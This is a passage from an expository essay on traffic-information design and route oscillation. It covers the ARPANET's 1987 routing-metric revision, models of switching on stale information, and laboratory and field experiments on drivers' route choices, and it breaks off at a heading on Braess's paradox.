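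A city could require all navigation services to follow the same policy, or supply the recommendations itself. Wu and Amin note that cities already tell app companies how much traffic they want on certain streets. But a common policy would have to cover every source of traffic information that drivers can easily check, and a company that ignored it could attract users with more accurate reports.

Deliberately vague information may also make users lose trust in a service. In Wu and Amin's example, once more than a quarter of drivers receive the signal, the service leaves 47% of accidents unreported. On those days, the main road takes 37.5 minutes and the side street takes 25. Drivers who discover that the service knew about the accident are unlikely to be reassured by better average travel times over the long run.

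Defenders of information design can reply that drivers in these models know the policy and still have a reason to follow it. The service could publish how it chooses its recommendations and admit that they will sometimes be wrong for an individual trip. This is more honest than presenting a distorted travel time as a measurement, but drivers would have to judge the advice by its average result over many trips. In the example with the steady and variable roads, drivers told to take the steady road save an average of 0.8 minutes by following the advice. But on 28% of those trips the variable road would have been five minutes faster, so drivers could easily conclude from a few bad trips that the advice was poor.

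Evidence suggests that services should not rely on drivers' goodwill. Bagabaldo and colleagues cite a 2020 study by van Essen and colleagues in which drivers followed 88% of recommendations to take their usual route but only 31% of those to take a detour that would help others.

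## Flatter signals and slower switching

A service can also weaken the oscillations while keeping everyone informed. It can flatten its signal by reporting smaller differences between routes than it measures, or slow the switching so that only some of the people who would gain from another route move to it at once. Engineers combined the two methods in 1987 on the ARPANET, the US computer network that preceded the Internet, after averaged reports had failed for years to stop its traffic from oscillating.

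### The ARPANET before 1987

The ARPANET carried data in packets over links between nodes. Every link had a published cost, and each node sent its packets along the path with the lowest total cost. In *The Revised ARPANET Routing Metric*, Khanna and Zinky (1989) call this choice greedy because it ignored the effect on other traffic, so it was a form of selfish routing.

From 1969, the routing metric for a link was the number of packets queued for it at the moment of measurement, plus a fixed constant. The queues changed so quickly that a single reading was a poor predictor of the delay a packet would meet. The constant reduced route oscillations but did not eliminate them, and some packets kept travelling in loops.

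In May 1979 the network switched to measured delay. Each node timed every packet it forwarded and averaged the delays on each link over ten seconds. If the average differed enough from the last published cost, the node sent the new figure to the whole network. It sent an update at least every 50 seconds.

The designers knew that this might be unstable. In their October 1978 progress report, *Routing Algorithm Improvements*, McQuillan, Rosen and colleagues used a mathematical analysis to identify possible instabilities and suggested ways to remove them. The 1979 system was far better than the old one and worked well in light and moderate traffic, but it oscillated in heavy traffic.

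Khanna and Zinky explain the oscillation with two equal links, A and B, that join two regions. If most of the traffic uses A, the next update shows a long delay on A and a short one on B. All nodes recalculate their paths as soon as the update arrives, so nearly all the traffic moves to B. After the following update, it moves back. At any moment, half of the capacity between the regions is idle while the other half is overloaded.

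The ten-second average could not prevent this. Packets crossed the network in much less than a second, but updates came tens of seconds apart, so the traffic had plenty of time to settle on its new link before the next measurement. A ten-second average therefore usually covered only one half of the swing. It smoothed the noise in the queues but barely reduced the swing.

The wide range of possible link costs made the oscillations worse. In a simple queueing model, a link that is busy 75% of the time has four times the delay of an idle link, and one that is busy 95% of the time has 20 times the delay. Where a network mixed slow and fast links, a busy slow link could have 127 times the cost of an idle fast one, so in principle a packet would take a detour of more than a hundred links to avoid it.

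### The revised link cost

The engineers left the choice of paths alone and changed only the published cost. From July 1987, each node calculated it in several steps. It first converted the measured delay into utilisation, the share of time for which the link is busy:

$$\text{utilisation}=1-\frac{\text{delay on an idle link}}{\text{measured delay}}$$

This already flattens the signal, because utilisation cannot exceed 100% however long the delay grows. The node then averaged the new figure with its previous estimate, which is a recursive filter with α = 0.5.

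Next, the node converted the averaged utilisation into a cost. For a link of 56 kilobits per second on land, the cost was 30 units up to a utilisation of 50% and then rose in a straight line to 90 units at 100%. A full link therefore cost as much as three idle links of the same kind, so a packet would go at most two links out of its way to avoid it. Finally, the node limited the change in cost between successive updates to slightly more than half the cost of an idle link.

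Suppose the utilisation of such a link jumps from 50% to 95% and stays there. Under the 1979 rule, the cost rises at once from 2 to 20 times that of an idle link. Under the 1987 rule, it rises from 30 units to about 45, 60 and then 75 over the next three updates, ending at 2.5 times the idle cost. In practice the cost would often stop rising sooner, because some traffic leaves the link after each step.

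Khanna and Zinky used the network's layout and peak-hour traffic from July 1987 to calculate how traffic would respond to the costs that links reported. An average link would lose more than 90% of its traffic if it reported four times the idle cost, which the 1979 rule assigned at 75% utilisation. The 1987 rule assigned only twice the idle cost at that utilisation, and the link would then lose less than 30% of its traffic.

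The engineers also introduced new capacity gradually. A link that had just come into service started at its highest cost and attracted a little more traffic with each update. This kept traffic from shifting to the empty link all at once, as drivers might when a road reopens.

The table gives the network's performance in peak hours before and after the change.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic (kilobits per second) | 366 | 414 |
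| Round-trip delay (milliseconds) | 635 | 339 |
| Links on the path actually taken | 4.91 | 3.70 |
| Links on the shortest possible path | 3.97 | 3.24 |
| Seconds between updates from each node | 22.1 | 26.3 |

The delay almost halved although traffic had grown by 13%. Part of the drop occurred because packets happened to be going to nearer destinations after the change. But the delay for each link travelled also fell, by about 29%, and packets took smaller detours. Packet losses from congestion dropped sharply at the time of the change while traffic kept growing. Khanna and Zinky estimate that the revision raised the network's effective capacity by 25%. A before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than a controlled trial, but the sudden drop in losses is hard to explain without the revision.

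The revision also changed the equilibrium. In heavy traffic, packets no longer always took the path with the shortest delay, and a busy link kept more of its traffic than it would have under the 1979 rule. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from a better division of traffic rather than smaller swings.

Khanna and Zinky credit the longer average with slowing the remaining oscillations, which reduced the number of updates, and the limit on changes with keeping them small. Without the limit, the oscillations would have been much larger, although the flatter cost would still have stopped links from swinging between idle and overloaded. Averaging alone had not given the ARPANET stable routes under heavy load, and it was the least important remedy in the revised system.

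### How gradual the switching has to be

The 1987 limits rested on engineering judgement. *Adaptive Routing with Stale Information* (Fischer and Vöcking, 2005) analyses mathematically how cautious users have to be. In its model, a bulletin board lists the travel time on every link of a network and changes only at fixed intervals. Each user reconsiders at random moments, looks at one alternative path, and may switch if the board lists it as faster.

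If users always switch to the faster path, traffic can oscillate no matter how often the board is updated. If they are instead more likely to switch the more time they would save, traffic converges to a Wardrop equilibrium, provided that the board is updated often enough. In the conference version, Fischer and Vöcking (2005) find that oscillation is harder to avoid the more steeply travel times rise with traffic and the older the information can get.

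A version of the half-hourly example shows why. Suppose 1,000 delivery vans shuttle all day over two roads, and a trip on either road takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 100 vans using it. Each driver reconsiders which road to take every 10 minutes on average. The table gives the most uneven split between the roads in the lasting swing, both for drivers who always switch to the road reported as faster and for drivers who have a 10% chance of switching for each minute they would save.

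| Minutes between updates | Always switch | 10% chance per minute saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 525 and 475 | no swing |
| 10 | 731 and 269 | no swing |
| 30 | 953 and 47 | 929 and 71 |

Drivers who always switch keep moving at full speed until the next update, even if the roads differ by only a second. More frequent updates make their swing smaller but never remove it. The more cautious drivers slow down as the gap closes. During an interval of T minutes, they multiply a small gap between the travel times by

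$$1-\frac{T}{10}$$

With an interval of 5 minutes, each update halves the gap. With 15 minutes, each update also halves the gap but reverses its direction, so traffic still settles. Beyond 20 minutes, the swings grow until they reach a steady size. If travel times rose twice as steeply with traffic, or drivers were twice as likely to switch, the limit would be 10 minutes.

The same pattern appears when people reconsider once a day. *A Nonlinear Pairwise Swapping Dynamics to Model the Selfish Rerouting Evolutionary Game* (2013) simulates commuters who swap routes after a road loses half its capacity for a single day. When the parameter that controls swapping was 0.2 or less, traffic returned to the old equilibrium. At 0.25 and 0.3, traffic ended up alternating daily between two patterns, with larger swings at 0.3. These swings continued after the road recovered because commuters kept reacting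 to the traffic changes they had caused.

*Incentivizing Stable Path Selection in Future Internet Architectures* (Scherrer and Perrig, 2020) applies the cautious rule to information with a fixed age instead of periodic updates. Internet users choose between two equal paths and reconsider once per unit of time on average, using information that is 2 units old. Their chance of switching is proportional to the difference in delay between the paths and is highest when one path carries all the traffic. When this maximum chance is 100%, traffic oscillates forever. At 50%, traffic overshoots the equilibrium but then settles, and at 10% it approaches the equilibrium without overshooting.

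These results agree with the formula for the critical delay. An imbalance between the two paths doesn't clear by itself here, so the clearing rate a is zero, and the response strength b equals the maximum chance of switching. The critical delay is then 1.57/b, which gives 1.6, 3.1 and 15.7 for the three cases. Only the first is below the actual delay of 2.

If drivers in the two-road model switch gradually towards the split given by the logit rule, small imbalances follow the same equation as when a recursive filter averages the report. Slower switching therefore raises the critical delay by as much as the filter does, and it also leaves the equilibrium unchanged. As with the filter, drivers take longer to leave a road after an accident. But they can still see the latest travel times, so someone in a hurry can use them.

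### Where slow reactions do not help

Whether slower reactions damp a swing depends on how people adjust. Bianchin and Pasqualetti use a rule based on imitation. If r is the share of drivers who choose highway 1, and $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the current travel times, the share changes at the rate

$$\frac{dr}{dt}=\delta\,r(1-r)(t_2-t_1)$$

where δ sets how fast drivers react. Under this rule, drivers keep shifting towards the faster highway until the two travel times are equal. At that moment, more than half of the arriving cars are still heading for the highway that used to be faster, so it becomes the slower one. Under the gradual logit rule, by contrast, drivers start to move back as soon as the difference in travel times has become small enough.

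Nothing damps this overshoot on the two congested highways described earlier, whose outflow is fixed. In the model, if drivers reacted a quarter as fast, each small swing would last twice as long. If a few too many drivers chose one highway, the resulting difference in traffic would also grow twice as large before the others corrected it. Simply telling everyone to react more slowly would therefore make traffic on these roads worse.

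Bianchin and Pasqualetti propose a reaction speed that varies with congestion. In their example, the reaction speed δ at a junction is the total amount by which travel times on the routes ahead exceed their equilibrium values, so drivers react quickly when the roads are badly congested and hardly at all near the equilibrium. An app could achieve this by changing how often it updates its suggestions.

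They tested the idea on a simulated network of seven roads, where outflow always rises with traffic. Traffic kept cycling when the reaction speed was constant but settled when it was variable. This result is more encouraging than the two-highway case because it shows that regulating drivers' reactions can stop oscillations in a network with several junctions.

The remedy has been proven to work only when each road's outflow rises with its travel time, which excludes the two congested highways that oscillated. If the inflow to those highways just matches what they can discharge, the same choice of δ would change the timing of the swings without damping them, again by calculation from the model. An app would also have to know the equilibrium travel times, which change with demand throughout the day.

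Bianchin and Pasqualetti found that sensor data from two Southern California freeways on one Friday in March 2020 were consistent with their model. Traffic on parallel freeways can vary for many reasons, so one day of data cannot show that drivers' use of apps caused the variation.

### How flat the signal has to be

A service can use the stability condition of Garjani and colleagues to work out how flat its signal has to be. The signal can be the true travel time or any other figure that depends on the traffic on a road, and the condition is

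$$\ell<\frac{2\mu}{\lambda\eta}$$

Here ℓ is the steepest slope of the signal, the most that the reported figure changes when a road gains one unit of traffic. μ is the lowest slope of the outflow curve on an uncongested road, λ is the total inflow, and η is the drivers' sensitivity, written β in the logit rule above. The signal must be flatter when traffic is heavier or drivers are more sensitive, and it can be steeper when roads clear quickly.

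For two identical roads, this is the condition "b below a" in another form. Suppose one road gains x units of traffic and the other loses x. If the signal has slope ℓ, the reported figures move 2ℓx apart. Near an even split, the logit rule moves a share η/4 of the inflow for each unit of reported difference. The inflow to the busier road therefore falls by

$$\lambda\times\frac{\eta}{4}\times 2\ell x=\frac{\lambda\eta\ell}{2}\,x$$

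The response strength b is ληℓ/2, and the clearing rate a is μ. Requiring b to be less than a and solving for ℓ gives the limit above.

For the two roads studied by Krall and colleagues, with an inflow of 1.1, a clearing rate of 0.307 and a sensitivity of 1, the condition requires the slope of the signal to stay below 0.56. The true travel time has a slope of 0.92 at the equilibrium, so a service would have to shrink the differences it reports to 61% of their true size, showing a five-minute difference as three minutes. Small imbalances would then die out however old the report is. At an inflow of 1.2, the service would have to shrink the differences to 32% of their true size.

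These percentages match the highest safe informed shares, because halving everyone's response has the same effect on a small imbalance as informing half of the drivers. The two policies differ when a road is badly blocked. A flattened report still shows a very large difference, so nearly everyone avoids the road. If the service informs only half of the drivers, the others get no warning.

This calculation covers only small imbalances, because it uses the slopes at the equilibrium. Over the full uncongested range, the outflow curve of these roads levels off at its peak, so μ is zero and no signal with a nonzero slope meets the condition.

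How well flattening works also depends on how drivers read the signal. If they learn that a reported difference of three minutes means five, they can correct for it, and their response becomes as strong as before. If everybody takes the road with the shorter reported time, however small the difference, flattening is useless from the start. In the formula, η is then infinite and the permitted slope is zero.

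The ARPANET's nodes always took the path with the lowest cost, yet the flatter cost reduced the network's oscillations because packets had detours of different lengths. Avoiding a busy link meant one extra link for some packets and four or more for others, so a moderate rise in cost moved only those with a short detour. Packets with an alternative path as long as their current one remained a problem, since the smallest change in cost could move them all at once. The engineers reduced the number of such ties by letting the published costs of similar links drift slightly apart. Drivers who start from different places also have different detours, so a flatter signal may work better in a city than on two identical roads.

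Garjani and colleagues illustrate their method with five roads of different lengths. When drivers see the true travel times and are sensitive enough to them, so many choose the shortest road that it becomes congested at equilibrium. The researchers then search for a signal that satisfies the stability condition, keeps total travel time low, and doesn't differ too much from the true travel times.

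In one case, the resulting signal shows a travel time of 6 units for the shortest road regardless of traffic. The published figures imply that the trip actually takes 3.8 units and that 62% of drivers choose this road. Two other roads carry about 16% of drivers each. The signal shows 6.1 units for both, and the trips take almost 5.8. Drivers on these roads could save nearly 2 units by switching to the shortest one, so the result is not a Wardrop equilibrium.

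The reduction in travel time thus comes from dividing traffic differently, and the example doesn't show that a flatter signal stopped an oscillation. It does show that reducing travel time this way makes the signal less credible. Requiring the signal to be somewhat closer to the truth made it much more credible and barely increased travel time, but a gap of 2 units is large enough for regular drivers to notice.

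### Whether selfish users would slow down

The ARPANET's engineers could install the revised routing metric on every node, but drivers choose their own routes and can't be made to follow such a metric. Scherrer and Perrig study the same difficulty in proposed Internet designs that would let each sender choose the path its data takes. They say the body that sets Internet standards regards oscillation as a central obstacle to these designs.

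A sender can gain by breaking the cautious rule if everyone else follows it and is cautious enough never to overshoot. The path reported as faster is then faster, and stays so until the two are equal, so a sender who switches immediately benefits from it for longer. In the example with the vans, a split of 600 to 400 gives trips of 16 and 14 minutes. Under the rule, a driver on the slower road has an 80% chance of staying there, although switching would save two minutes.

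Immediate switching is riskier when the other senders overshoot before settling, because the report is sometimes wrong. Scherrer and Perrig calculated that, in the simulated case with a 50% maximum chance of switching, a sender would still do better by always taking the path reported as faster. The same incentive exists under MATE, in which routers inside a single company's network shift traffic gradually between paths, because it produces the same pattern of traffic. It doesn't matter there, since the company controls the routers.

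The incentive reverses if all other drivers take the road reported as faster. In the half-hourly example, a driver who takes the other road then needs 10 minutes instead of 20. Scherrer and Perrig examine mixtures of users who take the path reported as faster and users who take the slower one. An even mixture would keep the paths balanced. But following the report is the better choice when at most half of the users follow it, and doing the opposite is better when more than half do, at least if the reporting delay is long enough and travel time rises linearly with traffic.

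No mixture of the two is therefore an equilibrium. Self-interest discourages the most extreme overreaction, but it gives users no reason to stay with the mixture that would keep traffic stable. People also don't easily discover that they should do the opposite of what a report suggests.

Scherrer and Perrig conclude that the network has to give senders a reason to be cautious, and they design two ways to do this. In one, called FLOSS, each sender registers for a path and must keep to it for a fixed period. This period is longer than the information delay, so all senders see the current traffic correctly by the time they can register again. Anyone may stay on their current path, but only a limited share of those on the slower path may move. The network sets this share low enough that the faster path doesn't become the slower one. With a split of 600 to 400, at most a sixth of the 600, or 100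 senders, may move.

Routers enforce the rule by dropping packets from unregistered senders. Selfish senders then have no reason to break the rule, because those on the faster path want to stay and those on the slower path cannot gain by moving without permission. The traffic settles at an even split, and the network can then lift the restrictions.

FLOSS leaves senders stuck on a path that fails. CROSS instead lets senders earn the right to a backup path by solving a computing puzzle. The puzzle takes more effort than a sender would save by using the backup just for speed, so only those who badly need protection against a failure will solve it. Everyone else picks a path at random for each period, and the network repeats the draw until the split is nearly even. CROSS is more flexible than FLOSS, but it guarantees only an approximate balance.

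Both designs come with proofs that selfish senders would comply, though Scherrer and Perrig leave open whether stable traffic is worth the overhead. The overhead would be larger on roads. A router can drop a packet with almost no effort, but a city would need gates or cameras to keep drivers without a permit off a road, and would have to let them through when an accident blocked the road they had registered for. A navigation service could more easily limit how many of its own users it redirects after each update. That would slow the switching without asking anyone to ignore a recommendation, but only among drivers who don't compare travel times themselves.

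## Experiments with people choosing routes

The models above use an assumed rule for how drivers respond to a report. Economists can observe the response directly by paying people to choose routes in a laboratory while controlling what each person knows. In the experiment reported in *Congestion Information and Efficiency* (Management Science, July 2026), telling everybody about past traffic raised the cost of travel at first and lowered it later.

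### Six people and two routes

*Online Appendices to Congestion Information and Efficiency* (Noussair and Qiao, 2025) describes a game in which the same six people choose between a wide and a narrow route for 40 rounds. Each player on the wide route pays 1 point for every player on it, and each player on the narrow route pays 2 points for every player on it. In each round, a player earns a random travel value between 6 and 16 points, minus this cost, and 14 points are worth a dollar.

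With four people on the wide route and two on the narrow one, everyone pays 4 points. Anyone who switched would pay 5 or 6, so this split is an equilibrium. It is also the social optimum, which means that the price of anarchy is 1. If the number of people on the wide route is d away from four, the average cost is

$$4+\frac{d^2}{2}$$

One person too many on either route therefore raises the average cost to 4.5 points, and two too many raise it to 6. Because the equilibrium is efficient, the whole loss comes from missing it.

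After each round, informed players saw the cost of their own route and the number of people on both routes, and they could look back at these figures for all earlier rounds. Uninformed players saw only their earnings. They could not work out exactly what their route had cost, because their travel value was random and hidden. Each of the 48 groups played 40 rounds with nobody informed, 40 with three people informed and 40 with all six informed, in an order that varied between groups. The table gives the average cost in points, excluding each group's third set of rounds, where earlier experience affected the results.

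| People informed | First ten rounds | Last ten rounds | All 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.60 | 4.56 | 4.58 |
| Three | 4.57 | 4.44 | 4.52 |
| Six | 4.72 | 4.34 | 4.51 |

The differences between informing nobody and informing everybody were statistically clear in both the first and the last ten rounds, but they cancelled out over all 40 rounds. Groups with three informed people did not differ clearly from either. In the US sample, informing three people gave the lowest average cost over all 40 rounds, but that sample had only 12 groups. In the larger Chinese sample, informing everyone was best by the end. The experiment therefore gives only weak support to the idea that informing some people but not all is best.

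Information helped in the long run because players learned to keep their routes once the group had reached the equilibrium split. In Noussair and Qiao's data, fully informed groups that had just reached the equilibrium stayed there in the next round about 38% of the time in the first ten rounds and 65% in the last ten. For uninformed groups, the share barely changed, from 42% to 46%. An informed player can see that both routes cost the same, while an uninformed player with a low travel value may blame the route.

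Whether overreaction caused the early loss is less clear. If it had, an overcrowded route should have emptied too far in the next round more often when everyone was informed than when no one was. But by the same frequencies, an imbalance turned into the opposite imbalance 27% of the time in the first ten rounds with full information and 29% with none. Noussair and Qiao also report that over- and underreaction depended only mildly on how many people were informed.

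On average, 4.02 out of six uninformed players took the wide route, almost exactly the equilibrium number, rather than splitting evenly as Krall and colleagues assume. They knew that this route was wider, and they had practised for 20 rounds against computer players. This supports the objection that uninformed commuters usually know which road is normally faster.

Earlier information also remained useful after the researchers withdrew it. Groups that played without information paid an average of 4.59 points if they did so in the first set of rounds, 4.57 in the second, and 4.38 in the third, when they had already played with three and with six informed people. The last figure is slightly lower than the 4.46 points that groups paid in the third set with some or all players informed. Withholding information may therefore do little harm to experienced drivers, at least on roads that never change.

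### Choosing to be informed

When only half of a group was informed, the informed players usually did slightly better. In the first set of rounds they averaged 4.49 points, where lower is better, compared with 4.63 for the others. Over all three sets the averages were closer, at 4.47 and 4.53, and the difference could be due to chance. In the half-hourly example, by contrast, the informed drivers had the slowest trips.

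In a fourth set of rounds, players chose whether to receive information. They first answered yes or no to each of 13 offers, some with a bonus for accepting the information and others with a fee. They also stated how their answers would depend on how many others accepted. The computer then picked one offer at random and applied it to the whole group for 40 rounds.

Nobody was informed in 17 groups, one person was informed in 12 groups, and all six were informed in another 12. Only seven groups had two to five informed people. The average cost did not differ clearly between groups with none, one or six informed people. Because the computer chose the price, these results do not show how many people would buy information in a real market. But they suggest that a service would struggle to keep the informed share near one half by setting a single price, since people in the same group tended to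 answer alike.

### Simulated players

Noussair and Qiao also simulated the game with computer players who learn from experience. In one model, each player keeps a score for both routes, updates it after every round and chooses by the logit rule. The lowest average costs over 40 rounds were 4.59 points with nobody informed, 4.09 with three informed and 4.12 with all six.

These figures make information look far more useful than it was in the laboratory. Each is the best result from simulations at many levels of sensitivity, and the simulated players who achieved it were two to seven times as sensitive as those that best fit the real players.

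A different kind of model fitted the real choices better. Its players recall a few past rounds at random and take the route that did better in them. It fitted best when players recalled only two or three rounds. When Noussair and Qiao let simulated players recall more rounds, up to 30, the average cost fell whether none, half or all of the players were informed.

This result is relevant to averaging because a player who compares 30 past rounds is using an averaged report. But each simulated player drew a separate sample, whereas with a published average they would all respond to the same figure. The routes also stayed the same throughout, so old rounds were as informative as recent ones.

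### Two hundred rounds

A larger group may need much longer to settle. Selten, Chmura and colleagues (2007), in *Commuters route choice behaviour*, had 18 people choose between a main road and a side road for 200 rounds. The main road took 6 units of time plus 2 for each person on it, and the side road took 12 plus 3 for each person. At equilibrium, 12 people take the main road, 6 take the side road, and every trip takes 30 units. The social optimum is only slightly better, so again nearly all of the possible loss comes from fluctuation.

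In six sessions, participants learned only the travel time of the road they had taken. In the other six, they also learned the travel time of the road they had not taken. The number of people on the side road averaged very close to six but kept fluctuating until the end.

| | Own road only | Both roads |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the number on the side road | 1.78 | 1.67 |
| People switching roads per round | 4.82 | 4.27 |
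| Average travel time | 30.89 | 30.76 |

The travel times follow from the payoffs given for the same experiment in *Experiments and Simulations on Day-to-Day Route Choice-Behaviour* (Selten, Schreckenberg and colleagues, 2002). Fluctuation lengthened the average trip by about 3%, and fuller information removed only a small part of that increase. Selten and colleagues suggest that fuller information reduced switching because people no longer had to try the other road to find out how long it took. More information can therefore reduce fluctuation slightly, even if everyone receives it.

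Participants also responded to the same experience in different ways. About 44% tended to leave a road after a bad trip, which Selten and colleagues call the direct response. Another 14% did the contrary, tending to leave after a good trip because they expected the road to become crowded. The rest followed neither pattern strongly. Contrary responders partly cancel the movement of direct ones, so a model in which everybody moves to the faster road overstates the response strength. In every session, people who changed roads more often tended to earn less.

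In *Road traffic congestion and public information* (2008), Ziegelmeyer, Koessler and colleagues had people choose when to set out for a congested bottleneck. Showing them how many had left at each time in earlier rounds did not affect how well they coordinated.

### Showing what a switch would bring

An ordinary report can lead people to leave an equilibrium because it does not show that a road slows down when they join it. Helbing, Schönhof and Kern (2002), in *Volatile Decision Dynamics*, tested a report that accounts for this slowdown. Nine people, who did not know that crowding lowered the payoffs, repeatedly chose between two options that stood for roads. Option 1 paid 34 points minus 4 for each person who chose it, and option 2 paid 28 points minus 6 for each person who chose it. With six people on option 1 and three on option 2, everyone received 10 points.

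A person who moved to option 2 would then receive 4 points, and one who moved to option 1 would receive 6, but a report of both payoffs shows 10 and 10, so switching seems harmless. Helbing and colleagues showed each person the payoff they would receive after switching instead of the other option's current payoff. Compared with showing people only their own payoff, this raised average earnings three times as much as the ordinary report of both payoffs did.

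Switching did not stop completely. Quiet periods alternated with turbulent ones, which usually began when one person tried to do better than the equilibrium and the others reacted. The quiet periods grew longer as people gained experience, but Helbing and colleagues expect this learning to take longer in larger groups.

On a real road, one extra car barely changes the travel time, so a service would have to show drivers what happens if many of them switch together. Helbing and colleagues' formula allows for this. In the half-hourly example, a split of 520 to 480 gives trips of 15.2 and 14.8 minutes. If the service assumed that 50 drivers would switch at once, it would tell those on the slower road that the other road would take them 15.3 minutes. They would then have no reason to switch, so the small imbalance would remain but the swing would not start.

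### Individual recommendations

Helbing and colleagues next changed the conditions from round to round, so that keeping the same route was no longer enough. They told each person whether to switch or stay, and advised only as many people to switch as the next equilibrium required. To measure overreaction, they compared the number of people who switched with the number who needed to. Of the five ways they tested to inform people, individual recommendations produced the least overreaction.

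The recommendations were based on the conditions of the next round, which the computer knew but a navigation service would not. The improvement therefore comes from a perfect forecast as well as from giving people different advice. Still, the experiment shows that real people can follow such advice well enough to reduce overreaction, as the theory of private recommendations assumes.

People followed about 92% of the recommendations to stay on their route. They followed a smaller share of the recommendations to switch, and that share depended on how reliable the advice had been. Helbing and colleagues tested the effect of reliability by deliberately recommending too many or too few switches. Random errors did more damage than a constant error of the same size.

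People who switched routes also earned less on average than those who stayed, even with recommendations. Still, following the advice was generally better than refusing it. When the researchers charged for recommendations, few people requested them. The advice then became less reliable, and the whole group did worse. A service that relies on coordinating its users therefore has a reason to give its advice for free.

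### Warnings about accidents

Current information about an accident can also make trips longer. *An experimental study of the Online Information Paradox* (Wijayaratna, Dixit and colleagues, 2017) tested this with 12 groups of 12 people. Two ordinary routes each had one section that always took 10 units of time and another that took 1 unit for every driver on it. A shortcut joined the two sections that slowed with traffic. It normally took 1 unit, but 20 after an accident, which happened in a fifth of the rounds.

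The shortcut takes 4.8 units on average, which makes it slightly too risky to use without information. In theory, six people then take each ordinary route, and every trip takes 16 units. If a sign at the entrance to the shortcut warns of accidents, drivers can use it on normal days and avoid it on bad ones. Enough of them do so to crowd both congestible sections, and the average trip rises to 18 units. The roads are laid out as in Braess's paradox, and the sign makes the extra road worth using.

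Each group played 20 rounds with the warning and 20 without. The table gives the total travel cost for all 12 people.

| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted average | 192 | 216 |
| Measured average | 210.6 | 219.2 |
| Average in the last three rounds | 194.8 | 219.3 |
| Standard deviation | 24.9 | 15.5 |

The warning raised the average cost in 11 of the 12 groups. The measured effect was smaller than predicted because some people without a warning risked taking the shortcut in the early rounds. The effect grew as they learned not to. Experience therefore made information look worse, the opposite of what happened in the experiment of Noussair and Qiao. The harm here comes from the equilibrium itself, so learning to reach it does not help.

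The standard deviation fell because the warning made trips shorter in accident rounds and longer in normal rounds, which brought the two closer together. In accident rounds, an average of 2.2 people drove into the blocked shortcut when there was no warning, compared with 0.15 when there was one. The lower standard deviation therefore doesn't necessarily mean that information calmed the traffic. A city might still reasonably accept slightly longer trips in return for fewer very bad ones.

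A different network can reverse the result. Lu, Gao and Ben-Elia, in *Information impacts on route choice and learning behavior in a congested network*, also studied accident warnings given to drivers on the way. According to Wijayaratna and colleagues, the warnings in that three-route experiment made trips shorter and more predictable. The benefit shrank when participants also learned after each round how long the other routes had taken.

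Wijayaratna and colleagues summarise a 2014 experiment by Rapoport, Gisches and others in which each of two routes could be in good or bad condition. Telling people the conditions before they chose was harmful when both routes were always good or bad at the same time, but helpful when the condition of one route was unrelated to that of the other.

When conditions on the two routes are unrelated, the news helps because drivers can often learn from it which route to avoid. It can't help in this way when both routes are good or bad together, but it can still attract more drivers on good days to the route that is faster when empty, which selfish drivers already overuse. The theory behind the experiment predicts a loss if the routes take different times when empty and travel times rise ever more steeply with traffic.

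### Fresh reports and small groups

Most of these experiments varied who received information or how much they received. None compared newer reports with older ones, or plain reports with averaged ones. The reports described either the previous round or current conditions, so the results cannot confirm the critical delay or show which averaging window would work. A direct test could show some groups the last round and others the mean of the last five. It would have to hide the earlier rounds, since the informed players in Noussair and Qiao's experiment could have calculated such an average themselves.

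The laboratory roads also start every round empty, as in the half-hourly example, so the experiments test how people choose routes but cannot show a series of swings building up into a lasting jam.

Small groups also make withholding look worse than it would be in heavy traffic. If six people each take the wide route with a probability of two thirds, chance alone raises the average cost in Noussair and Qiao's game from 4 to 4.67 points, close to the uninformed groups' average cost. With 600 people on roads with a hundred times the capacity, the average cost would be only 4.007 points, because the randomness in individual choices mostly cancels out.

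Shared responses to the same report do not cancel out in this way. If everyone moves to the route that was faster yesterday, the swing does as much harm with 600 people as with six. A larger experiment might therefore find that withholding information helps more, provided the uninformed people still knew roughly how to divide themselves between the routes.

### Advice on real roads

Real drivers often seem to respond less to reports than modelled drivers do. One chapter of *The Potential of Social Routing Advice* (van Essen, 2018), a doctoral thesis at the University of Twente, analyses repeated trips on real roads in an experiment by the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute. For each of five journeys, drivers chose between two routes whose average travel times differed by at most 2.5 minutes.

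When drivers received travel times, they took the route reported as faster on 72% of trips. That figure overstates the report's influence, because many would have taken that route anyway. The share of trips on the route that was actually faster rose only from 66% without the report to 70% with it. Habit was also strong, with drivers taking the same route every time in 63 of 200 series of trips. Reports had more influence when the routes differed clearly, so these figures do not rule out overreaction when one road appears to be much faster.

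Van Essen tested advice to take a slower route for the benefit of others with 28 commuters in the Dutch city of Enschede over five weeks in early 2017. A phone app sent each commuter a route 15 minutes before they usually left for work. On two days a week it recommended a detour to reduce congestion, and on the other working days it recommended their usual route. Some participants received only a map and a short reason, while others received an explanation of how detours help and the travel times of both routes.

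The commuters read the advice in time on 269 trips, including 116 for which the app recommended the detour. Bagabaldo and colleagues cite the compliance rates from this test, which were 88% for the usual route and 31% for detours. Drivers left their usual route on 12% of the trips when the app told them to keep to it, so the advice may have changed only about a fifth of the choices when it recommended a detour.

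Commuters who took the detour mainly said they wanted to help traffic flow, while those who refused mostly cited the traffic conditions they saw or expected. The length of the detour mattered less than van Essen had expected, although it had made a clear difference in a separate survey in which 211 people imagined giving up either 3 or 7 minutes on a 28-minute trip. Survey answers about such sacrifices may therefore not reliably predict what people do on the road.

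The field test probably overstates compliance. The participants were volunteers, most of them university employees, and 79% scored as cooperative in a test of how they would share money with a stranger. But they were unlikely to see any benefit, because 28 drivers are too few to noticeably reduce a city's congestion. A larger scheme might gain support if it visibly shortened trips, or lose it if people noticed that others ignored the advice.

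Low compliance with detours is less of an obstacle to damping oscillations than to reaching the social optimum, because damping them only requires a service to persuade some drivers to stay on their current route. People followed advice to stay about nine times out of ten, both in Enschede and in the laboratory of Helbing and colleagues. However, the Enschede commuters already preferred the route they were advised to keep, and might have been less willing to stay on it if a rival app had shown a faster one.

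## Braess's paradox and the harm that information can do

In the experiment by Wijayaratna and colleagues, a correct and current accident warning made trips longer. The experiment used a road layout that the German mathematician Dietrich Braess described in 1968 to show that a new road can lengthen everybody's trip if drivers choose their routes selfishly, a result called Braess's paradox. Telling drivers about a road they did not know can do the same harm as building one, and fresher or steadier reports do not prevent it.

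### A shortcut that costs everyone 15 minutes

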